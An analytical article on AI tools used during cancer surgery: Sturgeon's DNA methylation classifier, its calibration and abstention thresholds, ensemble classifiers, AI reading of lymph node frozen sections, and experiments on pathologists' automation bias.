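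Sturgeon's developers trained it before the operation. They simulated thousands of short sequencing runs from each of 2,801 array profiles of brain tumours and normal tissue. For each run, they marked every site as methylated or unmethylated, kept only the sites in randomly chosen stretches of DNA, and flipped 10% of the readings to imitate errors. They then trained four networks on 36.8 million simulated runs to choose among 91 classes, regardless of which sites were missing. The finished system can classify a sample in seconds on a laptop.

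### What a score of 0.9 means

Neural networks are often more confident than their results justify, so an uncalibrated score of 0.9 may be right less than 90% of the time. Sturgeon's developers corrected for this with a method called temperature scaling. The network first computes a raw number z for each class, and the formula below turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

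T is the temperature, a number that the developers set after training. Suppose there were only two classes, with raw numbers of 4 and 1. The first class would have a probability of 0.95 at T = 1 and 0.82 at T = 2. The first class would be more probable in both cases, but at T = 2 its probability would be below a threshold of 0.95, so the system would abstain.

The developers chose the T that best matched the scores to the known diagnoses, using profiles they had kept out of the training. To check the result, they sorted the scores into ten bins and compared the average score in each bin (conf) with the share of correct diagnoses (acc). The average gap, weighted by the number of cases n_b in each bin out of N in total, is the expected calibration error:

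ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc_b − conf_b|

Calibration reduced this error from 0.025 to 0.002, which means the scores were on average within a fifth of a percentage point of the actual share of correct diagnoses.

This holds for simulated runs from the same reference collection, but may not hold for a new patient. The developers calibrated each of the four networks separately, but the final system reports the answer with the highest confidence score, which tends to make the reported score too high. Calibration also does not guarantee a low score for a tumour outside the 91 classes, although the developers found that such tumours usually scored low.

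### The price of a stricter threshold

The developers tested thresholds of 0.8 and 0.95 on array profiles from 68 children whose tumours the standard classifier had identified clearly. They simulated 500 sequencing runs for each child, 34,000 in all. The table gives the results after the equivalent of 25 minutes of sequencing.

| Threshold | Correct diagnosis | No diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
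| 0.8 | 95.3% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.95 | 86.2% | 13.8% | 0.5% |

The figures for 0.95 add up to 100.5%. The 13.8% reported as having no diagnosis is exactly 100% minus the share of correct diagnoses, so it probably includes the wrong ones. The true share without a diagnosis would then be about 13.3%.

In 1,000 runs, the stricter threshold would prevent 15 wrong diagnoses but withhold 91 correct ones, or about six for each error avoided. It is therefore better if a wrong diagnosis does more than about six times as much harm as withholding a correct one. Whether it does depends on the operation. A missing diagnosis does little harm if the frozen section is clear, while a wrong one could lead a surgeon to leave a curable tumour behind or to damage healthy brain for no benefit.

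Longer sequencing reduces abstentions even when the threshold stays the same. After the equivalent of 50 minutes of sequencing, the share of correct diagnoses at the 0.95 threshold rose from 86.2% to 90.8%, and the error rate stayed at 0.5%.

At one point between these two times, two of the 68 children accounted for 141 of the 155 errors. About one run in seven gave a wrong diagnosis for these two, while errors were extremely rare for the others. A low average error rate can therefore hide a high risk for a child with an unusual tumour.

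Sturgeon misclassified both children's tumours as closely related types, but such an error can still matter. One child had a glioblastoma that Sturgeon classified as a type with an H3K27 mutation. Doctors consider diffuse midline gliomas with this mutation incurable, and surgeons operate on them mainly to obtain tissue and preserve quality of life.

The 68 children were also the easier cases. The standard classifier had given no confident diagnosis for another 26 of the hospital's patients, even with the full array. For 11 of these, most of Sturgeon's simulated runs agreed with the final diagnosis, though often only after longer sequencing. For the other 15, the result was usually unclear.

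### Confident errors in other laboratories' data

Sturgeon abstained more often on real sequencing data from elsewhere. Its developers ran it on 415 public sequencing runs from 382 tumour samples. Another group had processed the sequencing data with different software. The table divides the results at a threshold of 0.95.

| Score | Correct class | Wrong class | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or higher | 252 | 8 | 260 |
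| Below 0.95 | 131 | 24 | 155 |
| Total | 383 | 32 | 415 |

At this threshold, Sturgeon would have abstained in 37% of the runs. Its best guess was right in 131 of those 155 runs, but this was far less reliable than its guesses above the threshold. Some of the runs covered very few sites, which may partly explain the high abstention rate.

Eight of the 260 confident diagnoses (3.1%) were wrong, which is below the 5% error rate expected at a calibrated score of 0.95. Four of the eight came from repeated runs of a single sample, and another confused two hormone-producing tumours of the pituitary gland. Confident errors made up 1.9% of all runs in this collection, compared with 0.04% when the developers reshuffled real sequencing data from 27 tumours at the Princess Máxima Center. The comparison is rough because the reshuffled runs reused the same 27 tumours, but it suggests that a hospital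 should check the error rate on its own patients before relying on the published one.

### Twenty-five operations

The developers then used Sturgeon during 20 operations on children at the Princess Máxima Center and five on adults in Amsterdam. The surgeon removed a sample about 5 mm across, and staff divided it between the pathologist and the sequencing laboratory. The laboratory extracted the DNA in about 20 minutes and sequenced it for up to 45.

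Sturgeon gave a correct diagnosis in 18 of 25 operations (72%) and no diagnosis in the other seven. With only 18 diagnoses, the true error rate could still be as high as about 15%. Sturgeon abstained in 28% of operations, while pathologists are expected to defer only 1–5% of frozen sections, although their diagnoses are usually much less specific.

Four of the seven abstentions occurred because the sample contained too little tumour. Another occurred because the reference collection lacked the tumour's class, and the other two were unusual cases. Longer sequencing does not help when a sample is mostly normal tissue, and Sturgeon may even classify such a sample as normal with high confidence. The developers counted this as an unclear result, and a surgeon would be wrong to take it as evidence that there was no tumour.

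After the fourth operation, the laboratory began, where possible, to extract DNA from up to three parts of each sample while the pathologist looked at the same parts under the microscope. The pathologist telephoned to say which part contained the most tumour, so their judgement influenced the DNA result before Sturgeon received any data.

### What remains after an abstention

When Sturgeon gives no diagnosis, the team relies on the frozen section and the patient's scans. The pathologist has normally reported the frozen section about an hour earlier, so the surgeon already has a working plan. The full methylation array can still identify the tumour after the operation, in time for decisions about drugs and radiation.

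The classifier's abstention matters more when the frozen section is also unclear. Bastiaan Tops, who heads a laboratory at the Princess Máxima Center, told the trade magazine Practical Patient Care that unsure surgeons are usually more conservative, and that some patients then need a second operation. Djirackor and colleagues sequenced DNA from six tumours whose frozen sections had been inconclusive and classified all six correctly, but that is too few cases to show how often DNA would help.

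The team may also be able to get a usable result. If there is more tissue, the laboratory can extract DNA from another part of the tumour. The pathologist can also look at the copy number plot, a chart the software draws from the same data to show which chromosomes the tumour has gained or lost. Deacon and colleagues note that a sample from the edge of a glioblastoma may be classified as normal tissue but still show the gain of chromosome 7 and loss of chromosome 10 typical of that tumour.

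Sturgeon's developers suggest that a pathologist could accept scores below 0.95 when the diagnosis fits the slide, the scan and the patient's history. This would give the surgeon more diagnoses. But a pathologist who accepts low-scoring diagnoses only when they match the slide will rarely use them to correct a misreading of it.

### Three classifiers instead of one

Deacon and colleagues tried to make the result safer by running three classifiers on the same data. Their software, ROBIN, combines Sturgeon with a second neural network and a random forest, in which many decision trees vote on the diagnosis. Each classifier has its own threshold, such as 0.8 for Sturgeon and 0.2 for the other network. The scores are not on a common scale, so a clinician cannot apply one classifier's threshold to another.

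The investigators sequenced 50 tumours during surgery in Nottingham. They counted a tumour as classified if at least two classifiers reached their thresholds within an hour of sequencing, which happened in 38 cases (76%). After 24 hours, too late to guide the operation, the leading diagnosis was correct in 45 cases (90%). More data did not always help. The software correctly identified one chordoma, a tumour of the skull base and spine, during surgery but classified it as normal tissue the next day.

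Deacon and colleagues found that Sturgeon tended to be overconfident early in a run, giving one diagnosis a high score and then switching to another as more data arrived. A team that acts on the first score above the threshold could therefore be following a diagnosis that changes minutes later. Requiring a second classifier to agree gives some protection. But all three classifiers were trained on the same public reference collection, so they share its gaps, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent tests.

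A correct class can still leave out information that changes a tumour's grade. Four astrocytomas in Nottingham had the methylation pattern and cell appearance of low-grade tumours, but their copy number plots showed the loss of CDKN2A/B, a gene region whose loss puts an astrocytoma in the highest grade. A surgeon told only the class would have thought these tumours much less dangerous than they were.

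Rapid-CNS2, from a group in Heidelberg, also combines methylation with other genetic tests. Deacon and colleagues describe its original laboratory method as too slow for use during surgery, and designed ROBIN to avoid that delay. The Heidelberg group has since published a study of its platform at several hospitals, using a classifier trained on a newer reference collection. Deacon and colleagues report that this classifier correctly identified some of the tumours whose types were missing from ROBIN's classifier. Updating the reference collection could therefore prevent some errors and abstentions that neither longer sequencing nor a different threshold would fix.

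### Reaching the surgeon before the dangerous part

*The emerging role of intraoperative nanopore sequencing on the neurosurgical strategy* (Eelkman Rooda, Sie and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Princess Máxima Center now uses sequencing in operations on embryonal tumours, a group of fast-growing brain tumours in children. Surgeons almost always keep removing tumour while the laboratory works, starting with the parts they would take out whatever the diagnosis. They need the result before they reach tissue next to important nerves, blood vessels or the brainstem, where they must decide whether removing the last of the tumour is worth the risk.

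The surgeons therefore send a sample as soon as they have exposed the tumour. According to Eelkman Rooda and colleagues, the result arrives well before the critical stage. In Oslo, where the analysis was slower, the median time from sample to report was 97 minutes and the longest was 161. Fifteen of 20 operations were still under way when the result was ready, but in the other five it came too late to guide the surgery.

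A pathologist compares the classifier's output with the frozen section before giving the surgeon a single diagnosis based on both. The frozen section may show only that the tumour is embryonal, which leaves open several types that require different operations. The pathologist can use the DNA result to narrow the diagnosis, or question the result if it does not fit the cells on the slide.

### A tumour in the fourth ventricle

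Eelkman Rooda and colleagues illustrate this with a patient who had a tumour in the fourth ventricle, a fluid-filled space between the brainstem and the cerebellum. The MRI suggested an embryonal tumour but could not show whether it was a medulloblastoma, the most common type, or an atypical teratoid/rhabdoid tumour (AT/RT), which is rarer and usually more lethal. The distinction mattered because the evidence for removing as much tumour as possible is stronger in AT/RT.

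The pathologist examined a frozen section during the operation and reported an embryonal tumour, more likely AT/RT than an aggressive form of medulloblastoma. Nanopore sequencing then gave a result consistent with AT/RT. With the two findings in agreement, the surgeon kept aiming to remove as much of the tumour as seemed safe. An MRI scan during the operation showed no remaining tumour.

The DNA result supported a plan that the frozen section already favoured. Eelkman Rooda and colleagues acknowledge that some surgeons would have removed as much tumour as possible based on the scan and frozen section alone. In their account, sequencing made the team more certain when it made the final decision. They do not report how the patient fared. A stronger test would be a case in which the DNA result contradicted the frozen section and the surgeon had to choose between them.

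### Operations that changed and operations that might have

Djirackor and colleagues concluded that a precise diagnosis "would have supported modification of the surgical strategy" in 12 of 20 patients. This figure reflects their judgement of what surgeons could have done, rather than changes surgeons actually made. They had also favoured cases in which the exact tumour type was hard to determine and useful to know, so the share would probably be lower among ordinary patients. If any of the 12 were among the five whose operations had already ended, the result came too late to change their surgery.

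They describe four of the patients in detail:

| What happened in surgery | DNA diagnosis | What the investigators thought it supported |
|---|---|---|
| The surgeon stopped because the diagnosis was uncertain | Glioblastoma | More removal |
| The surgeon stopped because the diagnosis was uncertain | Oligodendroglioma, a slower-growing glioma | More removal |
| The surgeon stopped because the frozen section suggested lymphoma | Medulloblastoma | More removal |
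| The surgeon operated again to remove a small remnant seen on a scan | WNT medulloblastoma, a type with a very good prognosis | No further surgery |

The third patient's case shows that a false suspicion of lymphoma can cut an operation short, and a false alarm from RapidLymphoma could do the same. The first case is less clear-cut, because Djirackor and colleagues argue that surgeons should take fewer risks with glioblastoma, since patients have little time to recover from any damage.

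Eelkman Rooda and colleagues cite three studies for their range of 10–20%, which sounds more like a record of real decisions. In one, by Djirackor and colleagues, the share was 60% and hypothetical. In another, Deacon and colleagues withheld all their sequencing results from the treating doctors, so the results could not have changed any operation.

Deacon and colleagues describe a child whose surgeon removed only part of a tumour while waiting for a full diagnosis. Nineteen days later, the standard tests identified an ependymoma, and the child had a second operation. Sequencing had given the correct diagnosis during the first operation, and the investigators think it could have spared the child the second. This benefit is plausible but again hypothetical.

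*How 'Sturgeon' guides the surgeon in pediatric neuro-oncology*, by Sie, Eelkman Rooda and colleagues, evaluates Sturgeon in use at the Princess Máxima Center. Its lay summary says that Sturgeon supported the planned approach in most cases and led to a meaningful change in others. The 10–20% range would fit this description, but it depends on the experience of one specialist hospital, and the same doctors wrote both papers.

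Sie and colleagues also link Sturgeon to fewer repeat operations, the outcome that would matter most to families. This association alone does not show that the DNA results were the reason, since surgeons may have gained experience or improved their scans over the same period.

Investigators could measure how often a result changes an operation by asking surgeons to write down their plan before they see the result, then comparing the plan with what they did. Eelkman Rooda and colleagues recommend studies of this kind. They doubt that a conventional controlled trial will still be possible once hospitals regard sequencing as standard, and suggest comparing similar patients across several hospitals instead. They also want investigators to record neurological damage and patients' own reports of their health, because changing the plan does not necessarily help the patient.

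### Knowing the tumour but not how much to remove

A correct diagnosis helps the surgeon choose an operation only if doctors know how much removing more of that type of tumour improves survival. For several embryonal tumours, the evidence is weak because most of it is retrospective and, as in glioma surgery, may partly reflect how safely surgeons could reach each tumour.

The evidence linking complete removal to longer survival is strongest for AT/RT, where it comes from several studies. In a rarer embryonal tumour called ETMR, nearly all of the few long-term survivors had complete removal followed by intensive chemotherapy, but their tumours may simply have been easier to reach.

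Medulloblastoma has four molecular groups, and Sturgeon can tell them apart. Eelkman Rooda and colleagues consider what each should mean for the surgeon:

| Group | Evidence on removing more | Their view |
|---|---|---|
| WNT | Very good prognosis and a strong response to later treatment | Protect brain function once little tumour is left |
| SHH | Leaving some tumour carries a small, statistically uncertain increase in the risk of death | Risky removal of the last remnant may not be justified |
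| Group 3 | Poor prognosis, but possibly only a limited benefit from removing more | The group alone does not justify a riskier operation |
| Group 4 | A trend towards better outcomes, not statistically significant | The diagnosis most likely to tip the balance towards full removal |

Djirackor and colleagues wrote in 2021 that complete removal probably improves survival in group 3. Eelkman Rooda and colleagues are more doubtful, so the two teams might advise a surgeon differently after the same DNA result. A count of operations that "should" have changed therefore depends partly on how much the investigators think surgery helps.

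Most of Sturgeon's errors in simulation came from two children's tumours, one of which was a group 4 tumour that it misclassified as group 3. By Eelkman Rooda and colleagues' reasoning, a surgeon given that wrong result would have had less reason to remove the last of the tumour.

Surgeons often aim to leave less than 1.5 cm² of medulloblastoma visible on a scan. Researchers derived this limit from past patients, and a surgeon can hardly measure it during the operation. Removing the last of the tumour can cause cerebellar mutism, in which a child loses the ability to speak for weeks or months.

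A child's prognosis also depends on more than the tumour's molecular group. Spread to other parts of the nervous system, extra copies of the MYC gene and, in SHH tumours, a TP53 mutation can matter more than the group, and the brief sequencing possible during surgery does not yet detect any of them.

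## Lymph nodes and frozen slides: dividing the reading between AI and clinician

When Sturgeon gives no diagnosis, the surgeon still has the pathologist's frozen-section diagnosis, because the pathologist reads every case. Researchers working on lymph nodes have tried to spare clinicians part of that reading, which can be divided between AI and clinician in several ways.

| Arrangement | What the clinician reads | AI errors the clinician can correct |
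|---|---|---|
| AI-first reading | Only the slides the AI calls positive | False alarms |
| AI-assisted reading | Every slide, with the AI's marks visible | False alarms and missed metastases |
| Referral | Only the slides on which the AI is likely to be wrong | Any error on a referred slide |

In a 2026 test of AI-first reading, surgeons had to look at only a quarter of the slides and rejected most of the AI's false alarms, but the metastases the AI missed went undetected. Referral did better in a retrospective study of frozen sections. The AI read five in six slides itself and referred the rest, making about as many errors on the slides it read as pathologists would have. The evidence on AI-assisted reading comes mostly from permanent slides, where the assistance often saved time and sometimes improved accuracy.

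### Which metastases change the operation

A sentinel node is one of the first lymph nodes to receive fluid draining from a tumour. Surgeons who found breast cancer there used to remove most of the nodes in the armpit, an operation called axillary dissection that can leave the arm permanently swollen. Two randomised trials, ACOSOG Z0011 and IBCSG 23-01, then showed that many women with small tumours and little cancer in the sentinel nodes can safely keep the rest.

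A frozen section of the node therefore changes fewer operations than it once did. *Current Role of Intraoperative Frozen Section Examination of Sentinel Lymph Node* found it useful in only 7.7% of the patients who met the two trials' criteria. The paper still supports the method, arguing that 24.4% of the patients who met the Z0011 criteria would have been undertreated without a dissection. But the trials had cast doubt on whether leaving those nodes in place is undertreatment.

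A macrometastasis is a deposit of cancer larger than 2 mm, and a micrometastasis is between 0.2 and 2 mm. Anything smaller, or with fewer than 200 cells, counts as isolated tumour cells, and pathologists still classify a node containing only these as negative. According to UCLA's *Breast Frozen Section Guidelines*, surgeons may ask whether a node contains a macrometastasis or, if the patient has had chemotherapy before surgery, whether it contains any cancer at all. A missed micrometastasis would seldom change the operation for a woman who has had no chemotherapy, but it could for one who has.

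Pathologists already miss most of the small deposits on frozen sections. In the study that defends the method, sensitivity was 81.8% for macrometastases and 11.9% for micrometastases. False positives are much rarer. *Comparison of intraoperative frozen section analysis for sentinel lymph node biopsy* reports that frozen section found cancer in 69 of 98 positive cases and gave no false positives in 166 negative cases. An AI system that misses micrometastases may therefore be no worse than current practice, but one that often mistakes healthy nodes for diseased ones would be worse, because a surgeon who believes it may remove healthy nodes, which cannot be undone.

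### Surgeons who checked only the AI's positives

In *Virtual histology imaging of lymph nodes via dynamic full-field optical coherence tomography*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested AI-first reading on 747 slides from 155 breast cancer patients. Their imaging method is related to the one in Claire but shows much finer detail. According to *Computer-assisted and image-guided surgery for surgical lymph-nodal staging of gynecologic cancer*, full-field OCT takes 5 to 15 minutes to produce images that resemble a pathologist's slide, without staining or repeated cutting. The dynamic version also records short videos of activity inside the cells, which helps distinguish a node containing living tumour from one that is only inflamed.

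The model alone had a sensitivity of 87.88% and a specificity of 91.94%. When surgeons reviewed the slides it had classified as positive, specificity rose to 98.39%, and the manual workload was 75% lower than if they had read every slide. These percentages fit a test set of 157 slides, 33 with metastasis and 124 without, and the counts below are reconstructed on that basis.

| | Metastases found | Metastases missed | False alarms | Healthy slides cleared |
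|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 29 | 4 | 10 | 114 |
| After surgeons checked the 39 positives | 29 at most | 4 at least | 2 | 122 |

The surgeons looked at 39 of the 157 slides, which accounts for the 75% saving. They rejected eight of the ten false alarms. The four missed metastases were among the 118 slides that the AI had called negative, so no surgeon looked at them.

The same limit applies to any AI-first system. If c is the share of the AI's correct positives that the clinician confirms, and r is the share of its false alarms that the clinician rejects, then:

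sensitivity after review = AI's sensitivity × c

false alarm rate after review = AI's false alarm rate × (1 − r)

Since c cannot be more than 1, review can at best leave sensitivity unchanged. In this test r was 0.8, which cut the false alarm rate from 10 in 124 to 2 in 124. A surgeon who also rejected three of the 29 correctly marked metastases would have lowered sensitivity to 26 of 33, or 79%. This could easily happen, since surgeons in the Claire trial rejected most of the software's correct marks as well as most of its false ones.

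With only 33 metastatic slides, the model's true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 72% to 97%. If all four missed deposits were macrometastases, finding them might have changed an operation. If they were isolated tumour cells, the misses would matter mainly in women who had already had chemotherapy.

False alarms also add up across slides, and the patients in the study had nearly five slides each. If errors on different slides were independent, about 34% of patients with five healthy slides would have at least one false alarm from the AI alone, and about 8% would still have one after the surgeons' review. The real percentages are probably somewhat lower, because slides from the same patient tend to be similar.

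The reported percentages don't show that a result changed anyone's surgery, because they would be the same whether the surgeons reviewed the images during the operations or months afterwards. The workload figure also measures the number of slides, not the time spent. At 5 to 15 minutes per specimen, scanning five specimens one after another would take a surgeon 25 to 75 minutes, longer than the 20 minutes a laboratory normally has for a frozen section.

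### A more sensitive AI leaves more to check

A developer can reduce missed metastases by having the software flag more slides as positive, but clinicians then have more slides to check. *Weakly supervised artificial intelligence for multi-cancer detection of lymph node metastasis* describes an extreme case, in which a commercial system from Visiopharm found all 46 metastases in a set of breast sentinel nodes, including 26 micrometastases. Its specificity was 41.5%, so it also flagged more than half of the healthy nodes.

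Suppose that 200 of 1,000 slides contain cancer. With the accuracy that Zhang and colleagues report, clinicians would check about 240 slides and never see 24 of the metastases. With the Visiopharm figures, they would check about 670 and see every metastasis. This would remove most of the saving in work, and the perfect detection rate is uncertain because it is based on only 46 cases.

Checking a positive slide can also take time. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Sentinel Lymph Node Metastasis Detection in Cervical Cancer* used software developed for breast and colon cancer, which marked a median of 128 places per case. The software ranked the marks by suspicion, but pathologists had to check all of them because even the lowest-ranked sometimes contained cancer. It found every macrometastasis and micrometastasis on the slides it analyzed. But in two cases the cancer was only in deeper sections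 of the node that the software never received, so neither it nor a pathologist reading the same slides could have found the cancer.

More than one product has a high false alarm rate. *Head to head comparison of 2 artificial intelligence tools* tested two systems on nodes from 455 patients with six types of cancer. Both detected macrometastases very well but raised many false alarms on 1,012 slides without tumour.

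### Reading every slide with the AI's marks in view

A pathologist who reads every slide can still find a metastasis that the AI missed. Most studies that compare pathologists with and without AI are only indirect evidence for the operating room, because they use permanent slides, which lack the ice damage of frozen sections and do not have to be read within 20 minutes.

The CONFIDENT-B trial of breast sentinel nodes, described in *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases*, is the closest to routine work. Pathologists took an average of 3 minutes 41 seconds to read a case with AI and 6 minutes 4 seconds without it, although the AI cases had more slides. The trial was not randomised, and the comparison is based on 27 timings, 23 of them from one pathologist.

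Overall sensitivity was 60% with AI and 55.8% without it. The gains were much larger for small deposits, at 30% for micrometastases and 27.3% for isolated tumour cells. The overall gain may have been small because the AI group had more of these deposits, which are the hardest to find. Even with AI, pathologists found only 44.4% of the isolated tumour cells. Any cancer that remains after chemotherapy may matter, so a surgeon operating then could not rely on a negative AI-assisted reading.

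Results from other studies differ on how much time AI saves. In *AI for pathologists*, which used 172 lymph node slides, the mean reading time fell from 54.7 to 42.1 seconds with AI. The investigators excluded slides with artefacts or poor staining and cases with an equivocal diagnosis, all of which a pathologist reading frozen sections must handle. *Region‐Based Segmentation of Lymph Node Metastases in Whole‐Slide Images of Colorectal Cancer* found almost no change for two experts who were already fast. Their median times were 15 and 25 seconds without AI, and 14 and 22 seconds with it.

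Time savings this small hardly matter during an operation. Most of the 20 minutes goes on freezing, cutting and staining the tissue, and the laboratory would also have to scan the slide before the AI could read it. If a pathologist is already at the microscope, AI is more useful for improving accuracy than for saving time.

A very large time saving may also be a bad sign. Gorczynski, Tarján and Neittaanmäki (2026), in *Deep learning-assisted detection of lymph node metastases in bladder cancer*, timed two pathologists on slides without cancer. With AI, the median reading time fell from 49 to 11 seconds for one and from 88 to 6 seconds for the other. Nobody can search a whole slide closely in six seconds. The second pathologist was probably relying on the absence of AI marks, which amounts to AI-first reading. In that case, the pathologist would have been unlikely to find any metastasis the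 software had missed, despite officially reading the slide.

### A reader who did worse with help

AI can also make a pathologist less accurate when its output is right. *Development and application of deep learning-based diagnostics for pathologic diagnosis* describes three pathologists who read ten specimens of early stomach cancer, first alone and then with AI, though not during operations. They judged, among other things, whether the cancer had grown into the submucosa, the layer beneath the stomach lining.

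One pathologist's accuracy on this question rose from 85.7% to 100% with AI, while another's fell from 100% to 85.7%. Each change amounts to one case out of seven. In the case the second pathologist got wrong, the software had correctly highlighted tumour cells 54 micrometres below the boundary. The investigators attributed the error to the pathologist's judgement, not the model.

The software's output was correct, so this was not automation bias. The pathologist may have seen the highlighted cells and misjudged which layer they were in, or may have been inconsistent on a borderline case, but a single case is not enough to tell which. Pathologists often read the same slide differently on two occasions.

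Pathologists can also give their opinion before they see the AI's. *AI-Powered Histology for Molecular Profiling in Brain Tumors* (Sakaguchi, Yoshizawa and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Liechty and colleagues that combined predictions from an AI and neuropathologists of whether a glioma on a slide had a mutation in the IDH gene. The area under the curve was 0.881 for the AI, 0.901 for the neuropathologists and 0.921 for the combination. The gain is small, but it suggests that the AI and the pathologists made partly different errors.

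### Frozen sections of the brain: CHARM and PICTURE

Referring slides to a pathologist requires a way to recognise those the AI is likely to get wrong. Early systems for frozen sections, such as CHARM (2023), which reads gliomas, concentrated on the diagnosis itself. PICTURE (2025) distinguishes glioblastoma from central nervous system lymphoma and also estimates the uncertainty of its diagnosis. A laboratory could use that estimate to decide which slides need a pathologist's closer attention.

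The uncertainty estimate is useful for referral only if it is high on the slides that the AI gets wrong. A system that confidently mistakes a glioblastoma for lymphoma would not refer the case to a clinician.

Referral would need to catch many errors in AI-assisted diagnosis of brain frozen sections. Sakaguchi and colleagues report accuracies of 85–95%, depending on the tumour, for distinguishing gliomas from meningiomas, metastases and lymphomas. At 90% accuracy, 100 of every 1,000 diagnoses would be wrong. If a referral rule caught 80 of these, the remaining 20 would amount to 2% of all cases, close to the overall discordance rate of pathologists' own frozen sections.

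### Sending the riskiest slides to a pathologist

The most detailed test of referral on frozen sections of lymph nodes is an older study, *Identification of misdiagnosis by deep neural networks on a histopathologic review* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2022). It used 2,362 scanned frozen sections of breast sentinel nodes from a cancer hospital in Beijing. The researchers trained 18 versions of a network, varying the design and the mix of tumour and normal tissue in the training data.

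Each network divides the slide into small patches and gives each one a probability of cancer. The probabilities form a heatmap, and a second program uses features of the heatmap to diagnose the whole slide. Chen and colleagues relabelled every slide as "easy" if the diagnosis was right and "hard" if it was wrong. They used these labels to build a decision tree that predicts from the heatmap whether a slide is hard. Unlike a confidence threshold, the tree is based on past errors, so in principle it can refer a slide to a clinician even when the network has diagnosed it with high confidence.

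To estimate how pathologists would have done, the investigators asked 15 of them to read 160 of the slides. They calculated separate error rates for healthy nodes, micrometastases and macrometastases, then applied these to the whole test set. The table gives averages over the 18 networks. The AI's errors on all slides and on referred slides were calculated from the published rates, which imply a test set of about 1,000 slides.

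| Slides | Share of test set | Errors by the AI | Expected errors by a pathologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the AI | 83% | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Referred | 17% | about 21 | 1.5 |
| All | 100% | about 25 | 5.8 |

On its own, the AI made about four times as many errors as the pathologists. After it set aside slides for referral, it read the rest with 99.5% accuracy, making about as many errors as the pathologists would have on those slides. If pathologists had read the referred slides, they and the AI would have made about 5.6 errors in total, compared with 5.8 if pathologists had read every slide.

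This near-tie may overstate the AI's accuracy. The calculation assumes that the slides the AI refers are no harder for pathologists than other slides of the same type. If they are harder, more of the pathologists' 5.8 errors would be on referred slides and fewer than 4.3 on the rest, so the AI's 4.1 would no longer match them. Some patients also had slides in both the training and test sets, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge may have made the networks look too accurate. The pathologists read ordinary glass slides, which they were used to.

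Among the kept slides, the type of error matters more than the total number. Four of the 18 networks made no mistakes on healthy nodes or macrometastases in these slides. Their only errors were missed micrometastases, which would not change the operation for many women. But the investigators chose these four after seeing the test results, and the same networks might do worse on new patients. The collection also contained no isolated tumour cells, so the study did not test how well referral would work when such cells matter.

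A second AI system would be a poor substitute for the pathologist, because a similar network would repeat many of the same errors. Together, the 18 networks misread 104 different slides, and more than ten networks misread the same 30. Some problems began before the AI read the slides, as when one scanned section showed the edge of the breast gland instead of a lymph node. A pathologist would probably have noticed that.

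A pathologist must still be available when the AI refers only some slides. If 17% of slides are referred and referrals are independent, about 61% of patients with five slides would have at least one referred. A hospital without a pathologist could not use the system for most of these patients unless someone elsewhere could read the scans. Chen and colleagues also have a pathologist make the final report on slides the AI keeps, so the time saved depends on whether the pathologist re-examines those slides before signing. Polit, Bahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Digital pathology and artificial intelligence in breast and gynecologic oncology*, likewise want pathologists to remain as back-up while intraoperative AI is tested prospectively.

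Referral would also make deferral rates harder to interpret. Suppose a pathologist defers 2% of all slides, and all of them are among the 17% that the AI refers. The pathologist would then defer about 12% of the slides they read, far above the 5% maximum set by Ireland's quality programme, despite being no more cautious than before. A laboratory that adopts referral would have to calculate its deferral rate from all the slides it receives, including those the AI does not refer.

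## Experiments on pathologists who receive wrong AI advice

Experiments suggest that an AI's output changes how well pathologists read slides, usually for the better but sometimes for the worse. When Chen and colleagues estimated what referral could achieve, they assumed instead that a pathologist reads a slide equally well whether or not an AI has analyzed it first. In the best-known experiment in pathology, AI advice made 28 experts more accurate on average, but in 38 of their 560 AI-aided estimates they changed a correct answer to a wrong one that the AI had suggested. No comparable experiment on frozen sections appears to exist, and the few experiments with surgeons did not isolate the effect of wrong advice.

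### One experiment, three papers

The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Pathologists do this routinely, because a genetic test may miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells.

Each participant assessed 20 images of stained tissue on a website without help, then assessed the same images two weeks later with AI advice. For half the images in each round, participants saw a ten-second countdown and the image blurred before time was up, though they could still answer late. The AI showed its own percentage estimate, two example cells and, on request, coloured dots on the cells it had counted. The advice was the real output of a working model, which was accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others.

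Three papers analyse the results. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reports how many correct answers the experts abandoned after wrong advice. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2025) examines wrong advice that matched an expert's own mistake. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the experts shifted their estimates towards the advice.

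All three papers almost certainly describe the same 28 people, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation. Each reports that 31 participants started and 28 finished, and the two later papers have identical breakdowns of age, sex and experience. The two earlier papers report the same test statistic, to two decimal places, for the effect of the countdown on reliance. The 2026 paper is also presented as an extension of the first.

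### Correct answers overturned

An expert who agrees with a wrong AI might have made the same mistake alone. To exclude such cases, Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as automation bias only if the expert's first answer was correct, the AI's was wrong and the expert's second answer was wrong. They counted an answer as correct if it was on the same side of 25% tumour cells as the true value, because one type of DNA sequencing needs at least that share.

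Suppose the true value is 20%, the expert first estimates 22% and the AI's estimate is 40%. A second estimate of 30% from the expert counts as automation bias, but one of 24% does not, even though the AI may have influenced it.

| | No countdown | Countdown | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-aided estimates | 280 | 280 | 560 |
| Correct answers overturned by wrong advice | 19 | 19 | 38 |
| Average error in those cases (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 | 23.6 |
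| Average error in all estimates without AI | 13.6 | 15.3 | 14.4 |
| Average error in all estimates with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 | 12.0 |

The reported 7% rate is 38 out of all 560 AI-aided estimates. The 560 estimates include cases where wrong advice could not have overturned a correct answer, because the AI was right or the pathologist's first answer was already wrong. Casu (2026), in *Five Strategies Against the AI Complacency Trap*, misreads the figure as 7% of the cases in which the pathologist had first been right.

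The rate among those cases must be higher, but none of the papers reports how many there were. If, for example, the AI's estimate was on the wrong side of the 25% cutoff for five of the 20 images, its advice could have overturned at most 140 correct answers, and the experts abandoned at least 27% of them.

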